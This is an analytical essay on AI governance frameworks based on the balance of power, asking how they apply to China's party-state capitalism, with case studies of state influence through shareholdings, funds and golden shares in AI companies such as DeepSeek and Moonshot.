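# Governing AI where the state dominates or companies act for the state

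## What power-distribution frameworks are and which societies they assume

A power-distribution framework is a method for judging AI policy. People who use one identify the main actors in a society and the kinds of power each holds, then judge a policy good if those actors can still restrain one another after it takes effect. The idea comes from constitutional theory. James Madison and the other designers of the United States constitution split authority between branches of government, and between the national government and the states, so that each part could resist the others. Writers on AI governance (the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use AI) have extended that reasoning to companies and, more recently, to AI systems themselves.

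Power-distribution frameworks are for spotting when an AI system gives one company or ministry a great deal of influence, such as over what people believe. The more common approach is to sort AI systems by risk. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has four classes, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and a system's class determines which duties apply. A chatbot that millions of people rely on for news could meet all of those duties and still give one company or ministry that kind of influence. Two recent frameworks set out the idea in detail, but neither settles whether or how it would apply in a country like China.

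### Four actors and five kinds of power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides society into four actors. People are individuals and communities, the State is government in all its branches, and Enterprises are corporations, banks and other centres of private economic power. The fourth actor, AI, includes only systems that everyone else has to plan around and cannot easily bypass, and whose outputs they treat as decisions. On this view, a bank that freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it is responding to another actor. Calling AI an actor does not imply that it is conscious. The paper argues by analogy with corporations, which lawyers came to treat as actors because people were already bargaining with them and suing them.

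The scheme has no separate category for universities, charities and international bodies. It groups each with whichever actor funds it and holds it to account, so a state-funded laboratory may count as an extension of the State. This is a minor rule for awkward cases, but the same logic could apply to any organisation that the State funds and holds to account.

The actors influence one another through five kinds of power. Economic power is the ability to give or withhold money, work and other resources. A bank uses it when it turns down a mortgage, and a shopper uses a little of it by changing supermarkets. Epistemic power is control over data and the systems that hold it. A landlord has this power over tenants if only the landlord can read the building's electricity meter, because the tenants cannot check their bills. Narrative power is the ability to influence how people interpret information.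 Two newspapers can give their readers different opinions of the government by presenting the same unemployment figure as a sign of recovery in one and a sign of failure in the other.

Authoritative power depends on people accepting that someone has the right to decide. For example, a footballer who gets a red card walks off even though the referee probably couldn't force him to. Finally, physical power is force or control over movement. Everyday examples are a locked door and a police roadblock.

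Any of the four actors can hold any of the five kinds of power. People have economic power as workers and customers, authoritative power as voters and jurors, and physical power as a crowd in the street. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues place epistemic power upstream of the rest, because whoever holds the data can read the market, choose the evidence that reaches policymakers, and supply the information a targeting system needs. They think AI is, for now, strongest in epistemic and narrative power.

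They use this to derive one check for each ordered pair of actors. The table gives their examples, with the actor that applies the check on the left.

| | On People | On the State | On Enterprises | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion | Consumer choice, strikes, lawsuits, pressure on reputation | Refusal to adopt, adversarial use, union action |
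| State | Law enforcement, surveillance, coercion | – | Regulation, antitrust cases, taxes, control of public purchasing | Legislation, bans, export controls, nationalisation, kill switches |
| Enterprises | Product design, pricing, availability, targeted marketing | Lobbying, regulatory capture, private infrastructure such as cloud computing, donations | – | Development, ownership, control of training data, limits on capability |
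| AI | Manipulation of choices, erosion of attention, polarisation | Speed that outpaces regulation, misinformation that undermines legitimacy | Automated decisions, price manipulation, market disruption | – |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list forms of leverage in general, not all of which are checks in the ordinary sense. A strike restrains an employer, but regulatory capture, in which a company bends its regulator to its own interests, removes a restraint, and an AI system that erodes people's attention holds nobody to account. The reader therefore has to pick out the entries that protect someone. One is private infrastructure, because a ministry that rents its computing from a cloud company would be hurt if the company refused to keep supplying it.

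The framework combines local and central institutions to keep the actors in balance. Communities could veto an AI deployment in their area, and any decision-making authority granted to an AI system would lapse unless someone renewed it. At the centre, an independent oversight body could demand documents and testimony, and a public supply of AI would mean that governments and citizens need not depend entirely on companies. All of these measures depend on institutions that already work. The local veto works only if a town council can refuse the national government without being punished, and the oversight body can compel evidence only if courts will enforce its demands against ministers.

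Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues confine their analysis to liberal democracies with market economies. They call how the same dynamics play out in authoritarian or state-capitalist systems "a critical but separate inquiry". In their closing pages, they propose later research on authoritarian regimes in which the State dominates every kind of power, and on state-capitalist systems in which Enterprises function as extensions of the State.

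Their scoring scheme suggests that the extension will take more than adding a few rows to a table. The scheme rates societies on two scales, aspiration and stability. Aspiration covers freedom to act, opportunity, innovation and trust. Stability is defined as no one actor holding too much power, the checks between actors still working, and the system being able to absorb shocks. Yet the grid that combines the two scales places authoritarian societies with concentrated power in the high-stability half. This contradicts the definition, because an authoritarian state lacks that balance of power however orderly it is. The placement would make sense if stability meant order and predictability, which a state can have with no checks at all. In a healthy democracy the two meanings mostly coincide, which may be why the problem is easy to miss.

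Their remedy for societies in that part of the grid is to open space for aspiration, but it is hard to see who would open it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, raises this difficulty about a different work, Matthijs Maas's long book on global AI governance, which uses the word "we" more than 400 times. Chesterman argues that talk of what "we" should do hides the fact that power holders have different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common end. Institutional design therefore cannot be separated from the distribution of power. Democracies have this problem too, since no government likes limits on itself, but an opposition party or a court can sometimes force a government to accept them. Under a dominant state, the officials who would have to open the space would themselves lose by doing so.

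### States and AI companies as partners and rivals

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) look only at states and AI companies, leaving out the public. They argue that earlier writers too often treated the relationship as zero-sum. They define power as the ability of either party to influence, constrain or enable the other, and describe four dynamics between them: a state strengthens companies, a state weakens companies, a company strengthens a state, or a company weakens a state. Each can work through political, economic or technical means. A state can strengthen its companies with subsidies or priority access to scarce chips, and weaken them with fines or by cutting off electricity. A company can strengthen a state by building its surveillance systems, or weaken it by ignoring censorship orders or threatening to move abroad.

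They illustrate each dynamic with a case. European regulation shows a state weakening companies, and deregulation under the second Trump administration shows a state strengthening them. China and Russia illustrate the other two dynamics.

The Chinese case is DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in July 2023. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models at a fraction of the cost. Singh and Reuel find that DeepSeek reinforces state power in several ways. Government services and hundreds of products run on its models, and security agencies have added them to surveillance systems. DeepSeek censors discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the persecution of Uyghurs and the status of Taiwan, as Chinese rules on generative AI require. Chinese officials can also point to its success as a domestic company that caught up despite American export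 controls on advanced chips.

This description is plausible, though it rests largely on press reports, and Singh and Reuel concede that they cannot measure how much power anyone gained. The greater problem is that the framework classes what it describes as corporate action. It counts even compliance with regulation as a company reinforcing the state, because obedience confirms the state's legitimacy. A firm that files regulatory paperwork in Brussels therefore falls into the same class as one that deletes Tiananmen from its chatbot's answers. The difference is surely that the Brussels firm could have sued, lobbied, complained to the newspapers or left, and the four dynamics do not measure whether a firm had such options.

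In the Russian case, the company is Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russians and Ukrainians talked to each other a great deal on its platforms. Its recommendation algorithms also helped dissent and alternative news circulate, above all among young Russians, while the authorities were trying to control the domestic media completely. Singh and Reuel treat this as a company undermining a state. But Russia banned both platforms in 2022 as "extremist organizations", and Singh and Reuel say their framework leaves out such countermeasures. The case also includes no Russian technology companies, so it provides no evidence of how they behave.

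### Authoritarian rule, state capitalism and party-state capitalism

Three terms from political science help to say what these frameworks are missing. People often use them as if they meant the same thing.

Under authoritarian rule, the public cannot remove its rulers in free and competitive elections, and courts, legislatures and the press cannot reliably restrain them. The term describes how rulers stay in office, not how much of the economy they run, which has varied widely among authoritarian governments.

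State capitalism, by contrast, describes an economy. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, use the term for mixed economies in which the state keeps a dominant and fairly autonomous role alongside markets and private firms. Its usual tools are state ownership, cheap credit, industrial policy and the appointment of managers. A state capitalist country need not be a dictatorship. Broader uses of the term include Norway, which has a state oil company and a sovereign wealth fund, as well as Brazil and India.

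Pearson and colleagues call the form that China's state capitalism has taken since the end of the 2000s "party-state capitalism". The Communist Party and the state have extended their authority much further into firms, including private ones, through changes in corporate governance and state investment. The Party also draws political "red lines" and expects companies and their owners to show loyalty by not crossing them. China's leaders' motives also changed after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and again after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 and 2014 how far American intelligence had reached into foreign networks. They came to treat economic questions as questions of national security and to put control and avoiding risk ahead of rapid growth. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2021) say more bluntly, in *Party-state capitalism in China*, that the Party puts its political survival before development.

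The label was still in use in June 2025, when *Party-State Capitalism* (Rithmire, 2025) applied it to a system that tries to rule through markets without giving up much control to private capital. Pearson and colleagues apply it mainly to large Chinese companies that work in strategic sectors, such as technology and communications, or make products with both civilian and military uses. They consider small firms serving the home market less affected. AI developers clearly belong to the affected group.

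### When a company is an extension of the state

A power-distribution framework can be undermined if the state holds most of the channels of influence, such as broadcasters, courts, police, banks and data, or if companies act as extensions of the state. Either condition can exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse because China comes close to combining them.

Before Russia banned Facebook, the state had a firm grip on domestic media but did not control this major platform. Any small autocracy that rents its AI from abroad could be in the same position. Its government may control every television station in the country, but the foreign supplier can still switch off the AI service.

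The reverse case would be a software company in a democracy whose only customer is the defence ministry. The company cannot refuse the ministry and stay in business, so in practice it acts for the state. It can't serve as a check on the government, but most other checks remain. Voters can still remove the government, journalists can report what the software does, and a judge can halt the contract. When the state dominates and companies also act for it, the losses compound, because the actors who might have made up for a compliant company are weak too.

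A company is an extension of the state if it cannot refuse a state demand without risking its business or its managers' freedom. This is a better test than ownership, because a state may own a company and leave its managers alone, or own no shares in a company and still control everything it does.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep secret what they know of it, and the Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to help the security services with decryption. These laws are some evidence that companies cannot act independently of the state, but not proof, since democracies also compel companies to hand over data. The test is whether a company can contest a demand in court or in public and stay in business, and the 2017 law's secrecy clause rules out contesting it in public.

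The treatment of prominent business people suggests what a manager might risk by refusing the state. In 2020 the Chinese authorities halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days before its launch, after its chairman, Jack Ma, had publicly accused regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". The same year a court sentenced the property magnate Ren Zhiqiang to eighteen years in prison, officially for corruption, after he had criticised the handling of COVID-19 and called Xi Jinping a clown. Pearson and colleagues interpret both actions as enforcing political loyalty, though they note that regulators also had ordinary concerns about Ant's financial risks and market power. Both men had only voiced criticism, not refused an order, so a manager considering a refusal may infer that it would be punished too.

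Chesterman recounts a public dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that Claude not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A company that can argue openly with its country's military over such a demand is not acting for the military, at least on that issue.

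A company may be able to refuse some of a state's demands but not others. Delta Air Lines is American and privately owned, and Beijing has no say in most of what it does. But in January 2018 it apologised, under Chinese pressure, for listing Taiwan and Tibet as countries on its website. Pearson and colleagues list about thirty such episodes, involving companies from Marriott to Apple, all of which had a Chinese market to lose. Most also did more business elsewhere, which limited what China could demand of them. A company whose staff, licences and customers are all in one country doesn't have that protection.

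## What happens to the checks when the state and its companies merge

The four-actor framework has twelve checks because each actor can act on the other three. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave state-capitalist systems to later research, so the calculation that follows uses their entries but is not theirs.

If every company in a country is an extension of the state, three actors remain: people, AI, and a single bloc of the state and its companies. Each can check the other two, which gives six checks.

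Two of the original twelve checks disappear. One is the state's check on companies, which consisted of regulation, antitrust cases, taxes and control of public purchasing. A ministry can still fine a company, but only when that suits the people who now run both. The other is the companies' check on the state. The main loss to the public there would be that a cloud provider could no longer refuse to serve a ministry.

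Eight more checks combine into four. People had one set of tools against the state and another against companies, and both now apply to a single bloc of the state and its companies. The tools still exist, but people can no longer use one actor against the other. Normally, a customer whose bank wrongly freezes her account can complain to a regulator, and someone who fears the police can choose a messaging company that resists them. Neither works if the bank, the regulator and the messaging company all answer to the same officials. The bloc's tools against people become stronger, because the bloc that can arrest someone can also cut off their payments and train tickets. The bloc's powers over AI combine in the same way, as do AI's effects on the bloc. Only the two checks between People and AI stay as they were.

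The count is only a rough guide. It gives a general election and a supermarket boycott the same weight, so going from twelve to six does not mean that half the restraint has gone.

A country could merge its companies with the state and still hold elections, so the next step is to assume that voting, protest and independent courts are gone too. Without independent courts, lawsuits against companies are no longer a check, and the loss of protest includes strikes and union action as well as marches. The table shows which checks remain, with the actor that applies each one in the left column.

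| | On People | On the state and its companies | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Choice among the bloc's own products, public opinion | Refusal to adopt, adversarial use |
| State and companies | Law enforcement, surveillance, coercion, product design, pricing, availability, targeted marketing | – | Bans, export controls, kill switches, ownership, control of training data, limits on capability |
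| AI | Manipulation of choices, erosion of attention, polarisation | Speed that outpaces regulation, misinformation, automated decisions, market disruption | – |

Public opinion remains a check, but a weaker one. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, in a book reviewed in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping* (Perry, 2024), argue that the Communist Party must find out what the public wants, and partly provide it, to stay in control. Because the Party can't learn this from elections, it relies heavily on mass surveillance. Public opinion can therefore influence policy, but the rulers decide when to act on it.

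Of the entries in the table that could protect anyone, the bloc's powers over AI are the most extensive. No company can go to court to keep its model running, so a merged state may be better placed than a divided one to switch off a dangerous system. But it still has to learn that the system is dangerous, and outside pressure is usually what brings such failures to light. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled because of COVID-19. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and public outcry forced ministers to return to teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the case to argue that an AI system cannot explain itself or win back trust after a failure, so people have to repair the damage. Where people cannot protest or go to court, far fewer of them can insist on that repair.

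### How four proposed safeguards would fare

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' rule that an AI system's authority lapses unless someone renews it depends on a legislature or some other body that can refuse. China once had a comparable limit on people. After Deng Xiaoping came to power, the Party's leaders broadly agreed to restrict how long anyone could stay at the top, but Xi Jinping overturned the convention. *Reshaping the State*, a study of the Party's institutions, cites the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith's explanation that the limit was a compromise between factions and never a binding rule. An expiry date on a police AI system would be at least as easy to extend as that limit was to overturn. Periodic renewal could survive at lower levels if provincial offices had to reapply to Beijing for permission, but it would then strengthen the centre.

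An independent oversight body needs members whom ministers cannot dismiss and courts that enforce its demands for evidence. The power to investigate would easily survive a merger, but independence would be lost. China's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which enforces Party discipline, is already a formidable investigator. Xi has used it for his anti-corruption campaign, which Perry says has punished more than four million officials so far. Yet according to *Reshaping the State*, the Party's rules bind ordinary officials without limiting the supreme leader. An AI inspectorate built on this model might catch a city misusing facial recognition, but it could not question whether the leadership should have the technology, so it would probably add to the leadership's power.

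A ban on AI in certain decisions, such as criminal sentencing or asylum claims, depends on courts that will enforce it against the government. Enforcing it against companies would be easy, but rules that bind companies don't always bind the state. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries, notes that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, such as face scans, exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement. A ban with a similar exemption would restrain everyone except the state, making the state relatively stronger.

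Public AI infrastructure, meant to reduce dependence on companies, is the safeguard most likely to backfire. It relies on a legal barrier between public services and the police. In Moscow, the authorities introduced Sfera, a system that lets metro passengers pay by facial recognition, as a modernisation. It draws on passport and local government databases. By 2022, Sania and colleagues report, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Police also arrested past protesters ahead of major holidays, before anyone had planned a demonstration. They could use a public chatbot in the same way if it kept its users' questions.

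These safeguards can fail in democracies too. American police must record a reason when they search the licence-plate database of Flock Safety, a private camera company, but investigators have found that the reasons are often too vague to audit. Israeli analysts were supposed to verify the targets recommended by a military system called Lavender, but investigative reports say they spent about twenty seconds on each, checking only that the person was male. Amsterdam did drop SlimmeCheck, a system that looked for welfare fraud, after audits found bias. It is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled. Free institutions seem to make correction possible without making it likely, and the British and American systems are still expanding. Six hand-picked cases cannot show how often democracies dismantle such systems.

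### The objection that the state is not one actor

No real government is a single actor, though the discussion so far has treated the state as one. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that government decisions emerge from internal coalitions and bureaucracies. This matters especially for China, because the most influential account of how its government works, "fragmented authoritarianism", describes it as divided. The China scholar Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard traces the term to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg.

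*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) gives the fullest statement of the idea. Below the very top, authority is split among ministries, provinces and cities, and a large project often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which can give orders to the others. Each therefore has close to a veto, so they bargain. The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s increased the bargaining. Local governments acquired money from outside the central budget to spend on their own priorities. Officials also argued harder for their proposals because they were less likely to be purged or demoted if they lost. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) added journalists, non-governmental organisations and once-peripheral officials to the list of those who could influence policy.

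The example can be redrawn with the bloc split between the agencies that promote industry and those responsible for security and censorship, each with its own companies. There are four actors again, so the total returns to 4 × 3 = 12 checks, even though nobody has regained a vote or recourse to a court.

Each half can now restrain the other by withholding consent, money or information, which partly makes up for the two checks that disappeared. If censors want to delay a new chatbot, its developer may find allies among officials who want the industry to grow. Ordinary people gain much less, because they face two bodies that can coerce them and have the same weak tools against both. They benefit only when one half happens to want what they want.

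Dividing power can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the data belong to whichever business, residents' association or individual collected them. Sania and colleagues find that informal data sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws, and that regulators struggle to control a network in which nobody is clearly in charge.

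Lieberthal and Lampton's own findings limit the objection further. Most of the research behind the model studied economic agencies, which had been the most open to foreign scholars. When contributors to the 1992 book looked at personnel, education and the military, they found much less bargaining. Bargaining seems to need tangible resources to fight over and policies loose enough to leave room for argument. Subsidies for data centres fit that description well, unlike political censorship. No scholar had enough access to the civilian security agencies to say how they behaved, so the research leaves a gap on police use of AI. The top leaders were also not bound by any rule. Even in the relatively open 1980s, hardly anyone questioned their right to make any decision they liked, including redistributing power among the agencies below them.

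Xi has tried to reduce the bargaining, partly through what the Party calls leading small groups, which bring the heads of several departments together under a more senior official. Xi chairs many of the most important ones, some of which are now called commissions. *Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics*, a chapter of *Reshaping the State*, explains that department heads comply because the group's leader has a say in their promotion. In 2009 a retired leader objected to the promotion of an official who had ignored his orders and skipped his group's meetings, and the promotion came through a year late. But how well a group works depends heavily on who leads it. A group on food safety worked well under Wu Yi, a forceful vice-premier, but it practically stopped functioning once she retired in 2008, and a scandal over contaminated milk powder followed.

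Scholars disagree about how far Xi has succeeded. *Embedded Authoritarianism in the Xi Jinping Era* describes the old bargaining order as fundamentally transformed. The Japan Forum on International Relations' *Policy process under Xi Jinping's administration* is more cautious. It examines military-civil fusion, a policy of joining military and civilian industry. Xi created a commission for the policy in 2017 and chaired it himself, but the military, the planning agency and the body that supervises state-owned companies still seemed to want different things. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reports that the internet, industry and market regulators still have overlapping responsibilities for AI. On this evidence, agencies can probably still obstruct one another over money and implementation, but not on matters the leader has clearly settled.

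### What to look for in the evidence

If this analysis is right, it should be possible to observe five things in countries where the state and its companies have merged.

Companies will probably refuse the state less often after a merger, because they no longer act as a check on it. Where the state is divided, they will probably resist by delaying or by appealing to a friendlier agency more often than by openly defying it. A lack of public refusals is only weak evidence that companies are refusing less, because secrecy laws can hide refusals. What happened to companies after public disputes is more informative.

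If the state and its AI companies merge, their models will probably follow official views. When the two are separate, a government that wants to influence how people interpret the news has to persuade or compel the firms that build chatbots. After a merger, it only has to instruct them. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require output to conform to "Core Socialist Values", as *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) explains, and providers must monitor content in real time. These rules do not prove that models comply. To show compliance, testers would need to ask Chinese and foreign models the same questions and find that their answers differ on politics but not on, say, chemistry.

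In a merged system, we should expect repression and innovation to reinforce each other. The original table treats public purchasing as a way for the state to discipline companies. Here it is also a way to pay them for surveillance tools, and police contracts may come with data that no private customer could supply. Better products would then make surveillance cheaper and lead to more orders. Evidence that police buy a lot of AI would support only part of this claim. We would also need evidence that police work makes the companies better at building products for other customers, since it might merely divert their engineers.

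AI will probably reduce the number of people rulers need. When citizens cannot vote, protest or sue, much of their remaining leverage comes from the government's need for soldiers, informers, censors and clerks, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI could do some of that work and so shrink the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. There is already evidence against this prediction. Minxin Pei, in another of the books that Perry reviews, argues that Chinese surveillance owes its reach more to people than to advanced technology. Cities divide neighbourhoods into grids of several hundred households, each monitored by cameras and by staff who report anything unusual. A fall in the number of these staff as the technology spreads would support the prediction.

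Finally, failures are likely to stay hidden for longer, and the state is likely to act very fast once its leaders know. The outbreak of COVID-19 in Wuhan followed this pattern, according to a study by Dali Yang that Perry also reviews. The city had just won national recognition for its governance and public health, and its mayor, who hoped for promotion, had reason to silence the doctors who tried to raise the alarm. Officials did not activate the national disease-reporting system, and the head of China's disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media. Once Xi gave the order, the authorities confined more than ten million people to the city for 76 days.

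Yang blames the concealment on fragmentation, not on Xi's centralisation. This weakens the hope that a divided state will be safer, because every additional agency or city government has something to hide from its superiors. A free press might discover what they are hiding, but division among officials does not create a free press.

It will be hard to tell whether AI failures follow the same course. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, finds that sources on China document plans and coordination more fully than cases in which someone challenged a decision and got it corrected. Such cases may be rare or just unrecorded. The clearest sign of the same course would be an accident that a company or city office knew about for weeks before Beijing did, followed by a nationwide shutdown within days of Beijing finding out.

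## How the Chinese state holds influence inside AI companies

Chinese officials can gain influence inside an AI company in at least six ways: buying its shares, investing through funds, taking a golden share, organising the Communist Party members on its staff, paying it as a customer or patron, or invoking its legal duty to assist intelligence work. They can also stop its staff from leaving the country and block its sale to a foreign buyer without any presence inside the company. The six methods differ in how much they cost the state, what officials can ask for in return, and how easily a company can resist.

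### Direct shareholdings

The state owns little of China's best-known AI companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) lists the state's shareholdings in fifteen "AI national champions", companies that the science ministry chose between 2017 and 2019 to lead fields such as self-driving cars and speech recognition. The average state holding at the end of 2024 was 6.17%. This overstates the typical case, because ten of the fifteen had no state shareholder and the camera maker Hikvision, at 41.6%, accounts for nearly half of the total.

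A minority stake can give a state-owned company influence over an AI company's strategy. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of the speech recognition company iFlytek, and held about 12% by 2021. In return, iFlytek set up a strategy committee with at least one China Mobile nominee, which advises on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. China Mobile also has a seat on the main board and another on the supervisory board. But it can still be outvoted, and it promised not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

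Two state entities together own less than 8% of the insurer Ping An. The chairman of one, who is also its Party secretary, sits on Ping An's board and its strategy committee. Ping An reported that it adopted all the committee members' suggestions in 2024, which Cheng and Lim take as a sign of real influence. They may be right, but companies tend to make such claims about their committees, and the report doesn't list who made each suggestion.

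It is hard to say when a state stake amounts to control. Cheng and Lim count iFlytek, Ping An and Hikvision as controlled by state-backed shareholders, but elsewhere they describe the state as a non-controlling shareholder of iFlytek and Ping An. They think the state keeps its holdings small on purpose, because a company with no visible state owner attracts less suspicion from foreign regulators and its founders can make decisions quickly.

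### State money that arrives through funds

A register of shareholders lists only direct owners. If a city finance bureau owns 40% of an investment fund, and the fund owns 10% of an AI company, the company's register shows the fund but not the city. Look-through ownership includes indirect stakes by multiplying the percentages along each chain of ownership, which gives the city 40% × 10% = 4% through this fund. An owner's total is the sum across all the chains that connect it to the company.

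In *Built and Owned* (2026), WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese corporate ownership, applies this method to five Chinese start-ups that build frontier models. Its data are a snapshot taken on 6 August 2026.

| Company | Who controls it | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder, with 81.6% | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, founder, with 51.8% | 18.1%, through eighteen government bodies |
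| StepFun | Unclear until the company files a new register | Shanghai state investors and China Life joined its January 2026 funding round; size of stakes unknown |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, co-founder, with 22.7% of shares after a July 2026 share sale, and 72.1% of votes when the company listed in January | No figure given |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

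WireScreen found that eighteen government bodies indirectly own shares in Moonshot's Beijing company. They hold these through its thirteen direct shareholders, which include the founder, the internet company Tencent and various funds and partnerships. None of the direct shareholders is a government body. The national pension fund has 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, the central agency that supervises state-owned companies 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou 1% and Shanghai's state-asset office 0.8%. The other thirteen government bodies have between 0.1% and 0.6% each.

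The state has less control over Moonshot than its 18.1% stake suggests. A pension fund that wants a return has little reason to coordinate with Yangzhou. A fund's manager decides how to vote its shares, and most of its investors have no say. Even if the state investors voted together, they would struggle to overrule Yang, who has a majority. Under China's Company Law, a company needs two-thirds of the votes to change its charter, merge or dissolve, so an opponent needs more than a third to block such a step. WireScreen separately records 4.5% for state enterprises, 3.6% for guidance funds and 1.8% for state-linked insurers. If none of these holdings overlapped and all these investors voted with the eighteen government bodies, they would have 28%, which is too little to block such a step.

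The figures are also incomplete because Chinese records do not cover foreign holding companies. Several of these start-ups were set up with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, above the Chinese company that employs the staff and has the licences. Regulators have been pressing companies to give up the foreign holding company, and StepFun did so in April 2026. WireScreen expects MiniMax to be the only one of the five to keep one. Look-through tracing also treats Tencent, which has invested in all five, as a private owner, and whether that is right depends on how freely Tencent can refuse the state.

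Guidance funds are pools of public money that governments set up to draw private investment into industries they favour. Local governments often want the companies they fund to open offices or factories nearby. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) compares government venture capital funds in China with private ones. The government funds invested more widely across the country and chose AI companies with weaker records, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private funds also tended to invest in companies after government funds had, especially when the backing came from a company's home-town government.

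This suggests that an early government investment helps a company beyond the cash itself, because it attracts other investors. It doesn't prove that officials are good at picking promising companies, since a local government that owns part of a company may also send it contracts and permits, which would make it grow faster whatever its merits. The comparison also doesn't show that the funds changed what companies built. An early investor has the most influence before a company has other sources of money, and by 2026 the leading developers had plenty of other funding.

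### Who votes at DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang, the founder, supplied about 20 billion yuan of this himself. Many people had expected a state fund for the chip industry to lead the round instead.

Other investors could not buy DeepSeek shares directly. They had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and the manager of such a partnership decides how to vote its shares. They also had to promise not to sell for five years. WireScreen reports one exception, the national AI fund, whose 0.28% is the only outside stake with a vote.

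A second account, 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, gives the same terms and adds that the fund paid 1 billion yuan and is free to sell its stake. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts the payment at about 980 million yuan. If that bought 0.28%, the company was worth about 350 billion yuan, which is between the valuations that 机器之心 and Jiang report. The size of the stake is therefore fairly certain, but the voting terms are less so because they come from unnamed people, possibly the same ones in every account.

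Company filings give firmer evidence about DeepSeek's second round, which raised about 105.5 billion yuan. In November 2026 a new partnership appeared on DeepSeek's register with a 17.265% stake. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reports that the same company manages this partnership and the June one, and that Liang owns 99% of that company. He can therefore vote the shares that both groups of investors paid for.

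State investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The Information's article says the investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. China Mobile and a unit of Citic Securities, a state-backed investment bank, each provided about 7.7% of the partnership's capital, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

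The state's new share of DeepSeek is roughly 4.6%, since 27% of 105.5 billion yuan is 28.5 billion and the company is valued at 615.5 billion. With what remains of their earlier stake, state investors now hold nearly 5%, about seventeen times as much as in August, but their voting power has barely changed.

The national fund invested another billion yuan, probably again outside Liang's partnership. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, which implies that the partnership raised about 104.5 billion. The round's total was a billion higher, which matches the fund's contribution. If the fund did buy shares directly, it now holds about 0.4% of DeepSeek, with voting rights.

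A vote that small cannot decide anything, but it comes with a shareholder's ordinary rights under Chinese company law, such as attending meetings and inspecting minutes and accounts. The fund's investment rules may explain the exception. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that at least one state investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules did not allow it to invest through this kind of structure. The national fund may have had a similar rule, in which case its vote was a side effect of that rule. Alternatively, officials may have insisted that the fund have a vote, even a small one.

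Investors had little leverage over DeepSeek. 杨 describes the company screening prospective investors and turning away one that several funds had been courting. Some asked for better terms and were told the terms were not negotiable. They also received little information about the company. When so many people want to invest, state money gives officials little power to make demands.

### Golden shares

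A golden share gives the state more control than its small stake normally would. The stake is often about 1%, but it can carry a veto over decisions such as investments or executive appointments, and it often comes with a board seat. If the veto covers executive appointments, the state can block a new chief executive even where an ordinary shareholder with 30% could be outvoted.

The Party proposed "special management shares" in 2013 for state media companies that it was restructuring, and the idea later spread to private technology companies. Cheng and Lim describe how the China Internet Investment Fund bought small stakes in subsidiaries of data-rich companies, including Tencent and Alibaba. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, controls the fund, so it can also take part in a company's internal discussions and hear about new products before they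 are released.

A golden share lets the state's director veto an appointment, but not make engineers build a better model. It gives no formal rights over sister companies, so a stake in a video platform does not necessarily extend to the laboratory that trains the group's models. The regulator could punish the platform without owning any of it, but the share gives the state early warning and a quieter way to object. The national fund's stake in DeepSeek doesn't look like a golden share, because WireScreen and 机器之心 mention a vote but no veto.

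### Party committees

Party committees cost the state even less, because the company provides the room and the staff time. China's Company Law obliges companies to accommodate Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more Party members work.

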